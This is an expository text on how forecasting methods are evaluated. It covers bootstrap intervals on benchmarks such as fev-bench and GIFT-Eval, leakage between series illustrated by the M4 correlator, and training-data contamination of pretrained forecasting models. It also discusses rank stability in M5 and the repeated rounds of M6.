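The main results on fev-bench score forecasts of the whole range of likely outcomes. Chronos-2, a pretrained network, was significantly better than every other model shown, with an average win rate of 91% against the other 20 models. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 came next with 83% and 80%, but their order is uncertain given the intervals. On MASE, TiRex had the higher average win rate (77.0% against 76.1%), while TimesFM-2.5 had the higher skill score against the seasonal naive method (30.2% against 30.0%). Amazon researchers built both the benchmark and Chronos-2, so it would be useful to check whether its lead holds on benchmarks from other groups.

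Shchur and colleagues prove that the average win rate over all opponents is a rescaled mean rank. It therefore changes when other models are added to the benchmark, as do the results of the Nemenyi test. The pairwise win rate depends only on the two models being compared, which is a good reason to base the intervals on it.

This bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as independent, and some clearly are not. Although the benchmark avoids using the same data at several horizons, it includes Texas electricity data at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly frequency as four separate tasks. A model that suits these series may win all four, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

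### Resampling groups of related cases

The GIFT-Eval benchmark reports results for 97 cases, each a combination of a data set, a frequency and a horizon. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, pointed out that cases with the same data set and frequency share data. They sorted the 97 cases into 55 groups, 34 with one horizon and 21 with three, and resampled whole groups. Each of their 10,000 draws contained 34 one-horizon groups and 21 three-horizon groups, as in the benchmark.

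If the three horizons of a data set always gave the same result, the 97 cases would contain only as much information as 42 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the grouping would be about a third too narrow. Some dependence may remain even with the grouping, because the hourly and daily versions of the same data fall into different groups.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a neural network of standard design could match the leading pretrained models. In each case, they divided each model's error by that of the seasonal naive method. They then took the geometric mean of each model's results over the cases and divided their network's mean by the other model's, so a ratio below 1 favours their network. The table gives the results on GIFT-Eval for MASE and CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution.

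| Wen and colleagues' network compared with | MASE ratio (95% interval) | CRPS ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 (0.987 to 1.041) | 0.995 (0.965 to 1.022) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 (0.977 to 1.032) | 0.985 (0.958 to 1.012) |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 (0.982 to 1.062) | 0.995 (0.963 to 1.031) |

All six intervals include 1, so we cannot tell from this benchmark whether the network is better or worse than any of the three models. This is not evidence that the models are equally good, since on MASE the network could be anywhere from 4% worse than Chronos-2 to 1% better. Leading models on a benchmark often differ by 1% or 2%, and these intervals are too wide to rank them.

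The results on a second benchmark, TIME, with 98 cases in 50 groups, were more decisive. The network's MASE was 4.4% lower than Timer-S1's (interval for the ratio 0.916 to 0.990), but the network was still indistinguishable from Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. A version trained on a wider collection of data beat the first version by 1.4% (0.975 to 0.995) but tied with Chronos-2, with a ratio of 1.000 (0.986 to 1.016). On CRPS, this version also beat TimesFM-2.5 (0.965 to 0.998).

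Wen and colleagues report 14 comparisons on TIME alone and did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons. The CRPS advantage over TimesFM-2.5 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.025, but a Bonferroni correction for 14 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0036, so that result should count as undecided too. The 1.4% gain from wider training data would also fail the correction. The widely trained version's advantage over Timer-S1, about 5.5% on both measures, would probably pass.

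An average over the cases also hides how much the order of the models varies. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 had a median rank of 3 among 14 models on MASE, but it ranked first in some cases and last in at least one. A model's average rank may be a poor guide for a forecaster with one particular kind of data.

### What the intervals leave out

A bootstrap over tasks or groups shows how the result might differ if the benchmark had contained a different mix of data sets of the same kind, which is useful because the choice of data sets is partly arbitrary. It does not make the data sets a random sample of the series that forecasters care about, so Newbold's old objection that nobody can draw such a sample still applies. Wen and colleagues also trained each version of their network only once, so their intervals do not include the effect of retraining from a different random start.

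For forecasting, the most important thing the redraws leave out is variation over time, because every redrawn benchmark uses the same hold-out dates and outcomes. On fev-bench, the daily M5 task evaluates 30,490 series on a single 28-day window. Redrawing the tasks changes how often that window counts, but it gives no information about how the models would have performed in another month. If one model did well because of conditions common to many data sets during the hold-out period, all 1,000 redraws will contain the same advantage.

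This would matter less if the relative accuracy of two methods stayed constant. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, argues that it often changes, and that tests which assume otherwise can produce spurious results. Smetanina's alternative estimates how the mean and variance of the loss differentials change over time, then uses these estimates to compare the models. This requires a long run of dates for each comparison, which a benchmark with one or a few origins per series lacks. The benchmark's interval can be narrow and still be a poor guide to the methods' relative accuracy next year.

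## When other series reveal the held-out values

Every test described so far assumes that the methods had no access to the held-out values. Hiding the end of each series guarantees this only for methods that learn from one series at a time. Many current methods learn from thousands of series together. If those series end on different dates, the estimation sample of one can cover the hold-out dates of another, and information about the hidden values can leak into the forecasts.

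### Two museums whose records end in different years

Suppose two museums in the same city publish monthly visitor numbers. The evaluator hides the last 12 months of each record.

| | Estimation sample | Hold-out sample |
|---|---|---|
| Museum A | January 2012 to December 2019 | January to December 2020 |
| Museum B | January 2012 to December 2021 | January to December 2022 |

Each cut is correct for its own series, but museum B's estimation sample includes all of 2020, when the pandemic closed both museums. A method fitted to museum A alone will forecast an ordinary spring. A model trained on both series can learn from museum B that visits collapsed in April 2020 and apply this to museum A. Even without dates, if the two records looked alike in late 2019, the model can learn that this pattern comes just before a collapse.

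No forecaster in December 2019 had this information. The leak helps only the methods that train across series, so subtracting one method's loss from another's does not remove it. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about such leaks from events like COVID-19. They also warn about a simpler kind that can occur within a single series, when someone smooths or rescales the whole record before splitting it into training and held-out data.

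### Copied forecasts in the M4 daily data

The M4 competition shows how much a method can gain by looking at other series. Its 4,227 daily series each cover 93 to 9,919 days, and contestants had to forecast the next 14 days. The organisers published the starting dates only after the competition.

A team of 24 students and an instructor at the University of Tartu entered a program they called the correlator, which Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*. For each series, it took the last 14 values and compared them with every stretch of 14 values, in any daily series, that had at least 14 more values after it. If the best match had a correlation of at least 0.9999, the program copied the 14 values that followed the match and adjusted them to the level and spread of the series it was forecasting:

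$$\hat{y} = (x - m_B)\,\frac{s_A}{s_B} + m_A.$$

Here $x$ is a value copied from series B to forecast series A, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 14 matched values in each series. If A ends with 10, 12, 11 and B contains 100, 120, 110 followed by 130, the forecast for A is 13. The program skipped any copy that varied more than 2.5 times as much as A's last 14 values. Where it found no match, the team used the median of five ordinary forecasts.

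The correlator found a match for 518 of the 4,227 series (12%). Its OWA on these was 0.092, on a scale where the naive forecast scores 1. (M4 treats daily data as non-seasonal, so the Naive2 benchmark is the plain naive method here.) Over all the series, the team's forecasts had an OWA of 0.903 with the correlator and 0.995 without it. M4's benchmark average of three exponential smoothing methods scored 0.979, so the forecasts with the correlator improved on the naive forecast by more than four times as much as this conventional method did. The team's actual entry scored 0.930 because of two programming errors, one of which left about half of the series unsearched.

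Ingel and colleagues then looked for longer matches by sliding every series along every other and computing the correlation over the whole overlap. They found 1,004 series with a close match, and some of the matches spanned about 4,000 days. The table gives the OWA of forecasts copied from these matches.

| Type of match | Series | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a series matches its own beginning | 12 | 0.482 |
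| The end of each series matches the beginning of the other | 202 | 0.030 |
| Two series match on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 |
| Two series match on different dates | 767 | 0.166 |
| All | 1,004 | 0.144 |

Leakage from later dates, as in the museum example, was the smaller part of the explanation. Ingel and colleagues used the published dates to check each use of the correlator and found that only 26% drew on data from the future. When they allowed it to copy only from the past, the overall OWA rose from 0.903 to 0.917, so about 85% of the gain remained.

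Real quantities rarely repeat each other's past with a correlation of 0.9999, so Ingel and colleagues suspect errors in the databases from which M4 took its series. Some series may contain the same data twice, and others may have segments in the wrong order. One series could be cut into three pieces and rearranged into an almost perfect copy of another. Some starting dates may also be wrong, since one pair of series with the same official starting date matches only after a shift. If so, the 26% figure is uncertain, because it relies on those dates.

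The correlator's score doesn't measure how well it would forecast a shop's sales next month. Daily series are only 4% of M4, so using the correlator on them would improve a score over the whole competition by less than 1%. The improvement matters more to anyone who uses the daily results separately or gives each frequency equal weight.

### Models that have already seen the benchmark

Pretrained forecasting models make the problem harder to detect, because they are trained on large collections of public series that the evaluator did not choose and often cannot inspect. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models. Of the 401 data sets they identified, 6% had never been used to train any of the models, and only those can serve as unseen test data for all 22.

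The names of data sets are not a reliable sign of whether they overlap. One public electricity data set is another one divided by 1,000, and a third appears under three different names. Two collections include ride-hailing data with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

Data from other series during the test period can also help a model that has never seen the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024. A model trained on bus, road and train data forecast metro ridership, which it had never seen. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped before the metro test period and 248 when the data continued through it, a 43% reduction.

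Most of the Madrid training series were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a case with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices from various countries, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. When the seven indices ran through 2020 instead of ending in 2019, the average error up to 1 May fell from 217 to 190 points. After that, the two versions were equally accurate. This timing is consistent with the network having learned about the crash from the other indices. But the evidence comes from one crash and one test series, and averaging over ten training runs does not make up for that.

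### Can an audit find the overlap?

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, try to detect contamination by training a model briefly on a data set and recording how fast its error falls and how far its parameters move. If the model was pretrained on the data, its error should fall quickly with little change in its parameters. Since this also happens when a data set is easy, they compare the model with four reference forecasters that have had no pretraining on time series. A simple classifier turns the comparison into a score, and the audit flags a model only if its score exceeds the scores of all the clean data sets used for calibration.

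The audit was tested on six models and 137 data sets, with the developers' documentation used to decide which data each model had seen. It did better than ten alternatives but was weak. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.125. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on contaminated and clean data sets, was 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The documentation is also an imperfect standard, because a data set it doesn't mention may still have been in the training data, and a listed one may have contributed only its earlier values.

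The documentation lists M4's monthly series as training data for four of the six models (Chronos, TiRex, TimesFM 2.0 and the first Moirai) and M5 for five. If Google also trained TimesFM-3 on M4, as it did TimesFM 2.0, the model's tie with a combination of classical methods on M4, described earlier, may overstate its accuracy.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid the problem by using unfamiliar data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME from 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, taken from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and competitions. They also compute the correlation between the variables in each data set and have experts review the most correlated pairs. This lets them remove redundant variables, such as nearly identical occupancy figures from neighbouring car parks, while keeping related economic indicators.

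Li and colleagues ran their audit on TIME and classified 97.3% of the 300 combinations of model and data set as clean. This is weak evidence that TIME is clean. If the audit clears about 97% of clean data sets, a balanced accuracy of 60% implies that it detects only about a quarter of contaminated ones, so it would have cleared most of TIME even if the data sets were contaminated. Chenghao Liu worked on both the audit and the benchmark. TIME's protection comes from how its builders chose the sources, which makes direct copies unlikely, but a new source can still cover dates for which the models were trained on related series.

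### How much contamination changes a score

The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment by the creators of GIFT-Eval, who retrained the Moirai model without any of the benchmark's test data. On the affected data sets, the original model's percentage error was 8 percentage points lower than the retrained model's at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones, and the gap was widest for larger versions of the model. But the two training collections also differed in other ways. The published table also repeats twelve figures under two data sets, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are only rough.

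Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect, if any. The published training files of Chronos include daily rainfall from some American gauges but not from others in the same network. Yang and colleagues compared four Chronos models on about 300 periods from each group, between 2010 and 2014. The Chronos models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. So did five models from other families that had apparently never seen either group, which suggests that rainfall at those gauges is harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, they concluded that having seen a gauge reduced Chronos's loss by at most 5% to 6%.

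They also planted copies of series in new training data to find out how many times a model must train on a series before forecasting it noticeably better. The number ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the model, and one Moirai model showed no effect even after 320. Chronos probably trained on each day of the rainfall records about once. TimesFM also learned from near-copies and from mixtures of a series with others, so related data could help it even if the test series was absent.

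A limit of 5% to 6% is reassuring for choosing between Chronos and the naive method, but it is larger than the usual gap between leading models. The rainfall study could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5% or more, and it covers only one model family and one kind of data.

General-purpose language models may benefit more, because they may have read about the events that moved a series. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compares forecasts before and after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The error of both models rose by about 13% after that date. The error of two forecasting networks whose documented training data exclude the test series changed by less than 2%, so the later period was probably not much harder to forecast.

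### One cut date for every series

Cutting both series on the same date and training every method only on earlier data fixes the problem in the museum example. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) does this by using a single split date for each data set. Many of its households have different first and last dates, so reserving the last 20% of each record would have let a model learn about the pandemic from one household and apply it to another. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting animal movements, gives every animal in a population the same split time if their ranges overlap, since one animal's track can reveal where nearby animals went.

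Cutting every series at the same date can leave some data unused or some series without held-out values. With a cut at the end of 2019, both museums' hold-out samples cover 2020, and museum B's last two years go unused. With a cut at the end of 2021, museum A has no held-out values. *MoveBench* also tests models on animals that are absent from the training data, so it has to leave those animals' earlier records unused.

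Series with the same hold-out dates also share the same shocks, so adding more of them soon stops adding independent evidence. Series that end in different years are more independent, but one can reveal another's held-out values. An evaluator can avoid this leakage and still gain independent evidence by using several common cuts, for instance at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019, and retraining every method at each of them. Retraining a large pretrained network this way is usually too expensive, so the evaluator has to test it on dates after its training data ends. Meyer and colleagues argue that the cut should come after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

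Publishing the dates, as Ingel and colleagues recommend, would let contestants and readers check for overlap. It would also make it easier to recognise a public series and look up the hidden values, so the dates are safest to publish when those values are not yet public.

Organisers can search for duplicates before they release the data. The R package *Exploit Data Leakages in Time Series Forecasting Competitions* (Talagala, 2024) looks for stretches that recur elsewhere in a collection, including shifted and rescaled copies. It is hard to choose how close a match must be. Lowering the M4 correlator's correlation threshold from 0.9999 to 0.99 increased the number of matched series from 518 to 1,772, but raised its OWA on those series from 0.092 to 0.709, so many of the extra matches were probably coincidences. The search also covers only the collection at hand, so it cannot find copies in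 an unpublished training collection.

### Private data and data from the future

Keeping the hold-out sample private protects it, but outsiders then cannot check the results, as with the marketplace data from Field Nation. Once the sample is published, the next generation of models can be trained on it.

Testing on data from after a model's release is safer. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares 13 methods on seven groups of series, all with a forecast origin of 1 January 2026. Pretrained models were best in five groups, the classical Theta method was best on electricity, and no method stood out on exchange rates. The paper describes the hold-out as later than every model in the comparison, but Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026, so that model could have trained on some of the test months. That possible overlap probably does not explain TimesFM-3's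 lead on daily and weekly Wikipedia page views, because the older TimesFM-2.5 came a close second on both.

A likelier reason is that Wikipedia page views made up most of the original TimesFM's training data. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places ahead on the others. Knowing how page views usually behave is a legitimate skill, and a later cut does not remove it. It is specific to page views, though, so a lead on Wikipedia data may not carry over to hospital admissions.

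The need for recent data also limited the design. Only eight complete months were available, so the monthly forecasts went eight months ahead instead of M4's 18, and each series had a single origin. The shortage is worse for newer models. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), on the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, includes a model released on 15 October 2026. The paper appeared the following month, which leaves a hold-out period of a few weeks. The researchers also produced those forecasts after the outcomes were known, so they keep a separate log of forecasts made before most of the outcomes have occurred.

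Live benchmarks require forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes cannot be in any model's training data. The M6 competition did this for financial assets. On *TS-Arena* (2025), forecasters must submit before the next value of the series exists, which may be within 15 minutes, and the platform scores the forecasts as the data arrive. *Impermanent* (2026) applies the same principle to activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

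So far, these benchmarks cover few kinds of data. The *TS-Arena* challenges all concern energy, with 10 to 24 series each and forecasts one to three days ahead. Forecasts this short can be scored within days, but a live version of M4's yearly task would take six years because its forecasts extend six years ahead.

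## Whether a ranking holds on other series and in other periods

Live benchmarks keep the outcomes out of every model's training data, but a live leaderboard still covers only one set of series over one period. The most direct way to test whether a ranking holds elsewhere is to repeat the comparison on similar data. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with M5.

### Rank stability

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, proposed a single number for this check. Rank stability is the average similarity between the rankings that a comparison produces on equivalent data sets. Data sets are equivalent if the evaluator would expect the result to carry over from one to the other, for example sales in other stores or in other months. The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation. For $k$ methods, where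 $D_m$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $m$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{m=1}^{k} D_m^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping first and second place among five methods lowers it from 1 to 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The same swap among 50 methods lowers it only to 0.9999, so a high correlation over many methods is weak evidence about which method is best. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore calculated it separately for the best 5, 10, 20 and 50 entries in M5.

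A comparison of forecasting methods is useful only if its ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still be worthless. Alphabetical order, for example, is the same on every data set and is unrelated to forecast accuracy.

### Two random halves of M5

They had no second data set like Walmart's, so they divided its 30,490 item-store series at random into two halves of 15,245. They ranked the methods on each half at all twelve levels of aggregation and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this for 76 random splits and averaged the results. The table shows results for the competition's measure and for two variants that weight the same scaled error (RMSSE) differently.

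| How the scaled errors are averaged | Stability, top 5 entries | Stability, top 50 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Competition measure: levels equal, series weighted by sales value | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Levels equal, series equal within each level | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| All 42,840 series equal | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An average correlation of 0.29 means that the order of the five best entries would often be quite different on another 15,000 series from the same stores in the same weeks. The ranking is unstable because the competition measure gives three quarters of the weight to the nine most aggregated levels, which contain only 154 series. When all series count equally, the ranking is almost perfectly stable, because 99.6% of the series belong to the three most detailed levels and the totals hardly affect it.

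The stability of the top 50 also varies by level. The last column of the next table shows the results of splitting the data by date instead.

| Level | Series | Random halves of the series | First 14 days against last 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Stores | 10 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Departments | 7 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| Departments within stores | 70 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Items, all stores together | 3,049 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
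| Items within stores | 30,490 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| All twelve levels, competition measure | 42,840 | 0.56 | −0.14 |

The ranking over all twelve levels together is less stable than the ranking at any single level, where the lowest stability is 0.60. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that the methods rank differently at different levels, so small changes in the data could change the combined ranking. They checked this by combining only total sales and the item-store series, with varying weights. As the weight on the total rose, stability fell and then recovered, as one would expect if different methods did best at the two levels. For the top 50 entries, a weight of about 5% on the total reduced stability only slightly. That weight gives total sales as much influence as about 1,500 item-store series.

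### The first fortnight against the last

Random halves of the M5 series cover the same 28 days. Anything unusual about those days affects both halves, so both can produce the same ranking even if it would not hold in the next month. To test this, Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 entries on the first 14 days of the test period and again on the last 14, using all the series both times.

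On the competition measure, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.14. It was between −0.20 and 0.10 on all nine error measures tried. With 50 methods, −0.14 is only about one standard error from zero, so it does not justify the paper's conclusion that entries which did better in the first fortnight did worse in the last.

Their choice of entries also lowers the correlation. They picked the 50 with the best scores over the whole 28 days, and an entry with a poor first fortnight could only get into that group by having a good second one. If thousands of methods were equally skilled and differed only by luck, independently in each fortnight, the correlation between the fortnights among the best 1% on the combined score would be about −0.8. A value of −0.14 among the top 50 is therefore compatible with real and lasting differences among the thousands of entrants, but it does show that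 the order within the top 50 is unreliable. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly expect broad conclusions, such as the success of models based on decision trees, to hold.

At the item-store level the correlation was 0.74. Some of the difference between this and −0.14 may come from the same selection effect, since item-store accuracy made up only a twelfth of the score used to choose the entries.

Hewamalage and colleagues also note that every forecast started from the same origin, so the first fortnight contains horizons of 1 to 14 days and the last contains horizons of 15 to 28. A method that forecasts well at short horizons and poorly at long ones would change rank even if the sales had not changed. They argue that this matters less than it might, because the item-store ranking held up well over the same two fortnights. That only partly answers the concern, because errors that build up with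 the horizon and are shared by many items would be almost invisible in single items but large in their totals. A better test would keep the horizons the same and change only the dates.

### Five whole test periods

In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) evaluated five methods on five successive 28-day periods ending on 19 June 2016, with forecasts for days 1 to 28 of each period. The fifth period determined the M5 results. Contestants had received feedback on the fourth while developing their methods.

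Three of the methods use LightGBM, the decision-tree software used by nearly all the top M5 entries. The recursive version forecasts one day ahead for every item in every store, then uses its forecasts as inputs for later days. The direct version doesn't use recent sales as inputs, so it can forecast all 28 days at once. Both add up the item forecasts to get totals. The department version forecasts the 70 series of departments within stores and divides each forecast among the items in proportion to their recent sales. The table gives the methods' scaled errors (lower is better).

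| Period | Total sales: recursive | Total sales: direct | Total sales: department | Item-store: recursive | Item-store: direct | Item-store: department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.824 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| 4 (feedback) | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.842 |
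| 5 (final) | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.885 |

For total sales, the recursive version was the best of the five methods in period 4 and the worst in period 5, while the direct version went from worst to best. At the item-store level, the order of the methods was the same in every period, except that second and third place swapped in period 1. The average rank correlation between two periods is 0.18 for total sales and 0.96 for the item-store series. The horizons are identical, so they cannot explain why the order for total sales is unstable.

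The effect on the competition's overall score was large. In the feedback period, the recursive version scored 0.477 and the direct version 0.652. A contestant choosing on those scores would have picked the recursive version, which then scored 0.660 against 0.510 for the direct one. The team that finished fourth had used a variant of the direct version and was surprised by its result, because it had done poorly in earlier periods. Ma and Fildes also reran the winning entry, a combination of six models. Their department version beat it in four of the five periods, but not in the last. They call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery". The results of the department version call for some caution, because Ma and Fildes built it after the competition, when the sales in all five periods were public.

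In their explanation, the error of a total is the sum of the errors on its parts, so its variance includes a covariance for every pair of series. The models are trained to reduce the errors on single series, which does not limit these covariances. With 30,490 series there are about 465 million pairs. If all the errors had the same variance and an average correlation of only 0.001, the covariances would supply 97% of the variance of the total's error. Ma and Fildes measured the correlations between errors and found that they shifted from period to period. Of the three LightGBM versions, the recursive one had the lowest correlations in the feedback period but the highest at most of the aggregated levels in the final period.

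### More series or more dates

A ranking can hold across random halves of the series and fail in the next month, because adding series does not average out a shock common to all of them. Suppose one method has a lasting advantage of 0.01 in average loss (all figures here are invented). This advantage varies from series to series with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each period shifts it on every series by a common amount, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If an evaluator has 30,000 series from one period and splits them at random, the same method will have the lower average loss in both halves about 95% of the time. The same method will be better in two different periods only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 60,000 series, the agreement between halves rises to 97%, but the agreement between periods stays at 57%. If each comparison averages twelve periods instead of one,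 two such comparisons agree about 92% of the time.

The item-store ranking in M5 held up over time, so period effects must have been small there compared with the gaps between methods. Period effects were large for total sales. An evaluator can't tell which case applies without scoring several periods.

Period effects arise partly because methods use the past differently. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, compared 14 models on financial data and found that their ranking reverses as the length of the training history changes. In their analysis, a complex model can beat a simple one only within a range of history lengths. With a shorter history it fits noise, and with a longer one it learns relationships that no longer hold.

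Some published stability checks vary neither the dates nor the kind of data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes ten versions of parts of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, each with a new random draw of artificial changes to the series. In the short-horizon suite, the rank correlation between two versions averages 0.987, and in the medium- and long-horizon suites the ranking never changes. The random draw therefore hardly affects the ranking, but every version starts from the same data.

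*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* varies the number of series by repeatedly drawing random subsets from 190 variables and scoring the models on each. With 10 to 40 variables, a size typical of earlier benchmarks of this type, the models' ranges of scores overlap so much that their order can change substantially from one subset to the next. The ranges narrow as the subsets grow, but this is partly because larger subsets of the same 190 variables share more of their members, and a subset of all 190 is always the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 40 variables are too few, but weaker evidence that 190 are enough.

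Live benchmarks will eventually cover many periods. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores pretrained models on 17 continuously updated data sets, ranging from river flow to web traffic, and reports that the ranking differs markedly from those on fixed benchmarks. The data sets and some of the error measures also differ, so the passage of time may explain only part of the change.

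### Twelve live rounds in M6

Ma and Fildes recommended that future competitions, such as M6, use several test periods. The first, third, fourth and fifth M competitions had each scored a single hold-out block, but M6 used twelve. Its submission dates were four weeks apart, from March 2022 to January 2023 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Each forecast covered the following four weeks, so the test periods did not overlap.

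The task was also new. Contestants submitted a portfolio and, for each of 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, the probabilities that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100. The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of each fifth, and the investment benchmark held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

| Result for the 163 teams that entered at the start | Forecasts | Investments |
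|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark over the whole year | 38 | 47 |
| Beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds | 3 | 0 |

A team with an even chance of beating the benchmark in each round would have about a 1 in 4,096 chance of beating it in all twelve. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for three of the 163 teams doing so, unless they all relied on a market condition that lasted the whole year. But the gains were small, and none of the eleven teams that beat both benchmarks over the year improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%.

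The evidence on investments is much weaker. One team beat the benchmark in eleven rounds and three teams did so in nine, which is no more than one would expect from luck. The monthly figures also look unreliable. For the ninth round, the same table gives a benchmark return of 11.0%, an average team return of 2.8% with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, and 64% of the teams earning more than the benchmark, which cannot all be right. Makridakis and colleagues say that it would take much longer than a year to separate skill from luck in the investments.

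One drawback of repeated rounds is that contestants stop taking part. When a team sent nothing new, the organisers reused its last submission. Only 26 of the 163 teams sent a new submission in every round, and 39 submitted only once. By the last round, 42.5% of entries were more than six months old. The yearly ranking therefore compares recent forecasts with old ones. All five prize-winners in forecasting had updated in every round, although across all teams the number of submissions was only weakly related to the score.

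Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, had foreseen the drop-outs and suggested that contestants submit their code so that the organisers could run it at as many origins as they like. This would also keep each method fixed from round to round. In M6, teams could change their methods at any time, so a consistent team may not have used the same method throughout.

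### What a sample of series can stand for

Comparing rankings on halves of M5 tests only whether they hold for other Walmart sales, but most people who read the results want to forecast something else. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues distinguish generic competitions such as M4, which mix many subjects and frequencies, from specific ones such as M5. A generic competition can identify practices that work on average over diverse data, but its winner may not be the best choice for any one subject. A specific competition closely resembles one real task, but its findings may not apply beyond it. In their example, the results from M5's ten American stores in 2016 need not hold for a Chinese grocer in the same year or for another American grocer in 2021.

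Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, compared the M5 series with 174,654 series of daily grocery sales from Corporación Favorita's stores in Ecuador and 7,248 from a Greek supermarket chain. They described every series by 42 features, such as the share of days without sales and the strength of trends, and used these to place all the series on a two-dimensional map, with similar series close together. When they divided the map into a grid of 900 squares, only 2.5% of the Ecuadorian series and 0.4% of the Greek ones fell in squares that contained no M5 series. They concluded that the M5 findings can be relevant to other retailers.

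This test is lenient, since a single M5 series is enough to count a square as covered. The mix of series differs greatly between the datasets. Items that sell only now and then, in fairly steady amounts, make up 73% of the M5 series but 25% of the Ecuadorian ones and 30% of the Greek ones.

An average over series depends on that mix. Suppose method A's MASE is 0.02 lower than method B's on these intermittent series and 0.02 higher on all the others (invented figures). A's average MASE is then 0.009 lower than B's with M5's mix but 0.010 higher with the Ecuadorian mix, so the ranking reverses even though both data sets contain every kind of series.

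The ranking of methods can change from one kind of series to another. When Islam and Mohammed sorted marketplace customers into four groups by spending pattern, three different methods led the groups. DeepAR, a neural network, had the best average over all customers but came first in only two groups. A method designed for irregular demand came first in the intermittent group.

Theodorou and colleagues, three of whom had organised M5, compared the data but not the performance of the methods. A direct test would run the M5 entries on the Ecuadorian and Greek sales and check whether the ranking holds. The comparison also leaves out prices and promotions, on which many forecasts rely. All three firms sell mainly groceries in physical shops, so an online retailer has less reason to expect the same ranking. A grocer with a different mix of series types can at least correct for that difference by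 weighting each method's M5 error on each type by that type's share of the grocer's own range.
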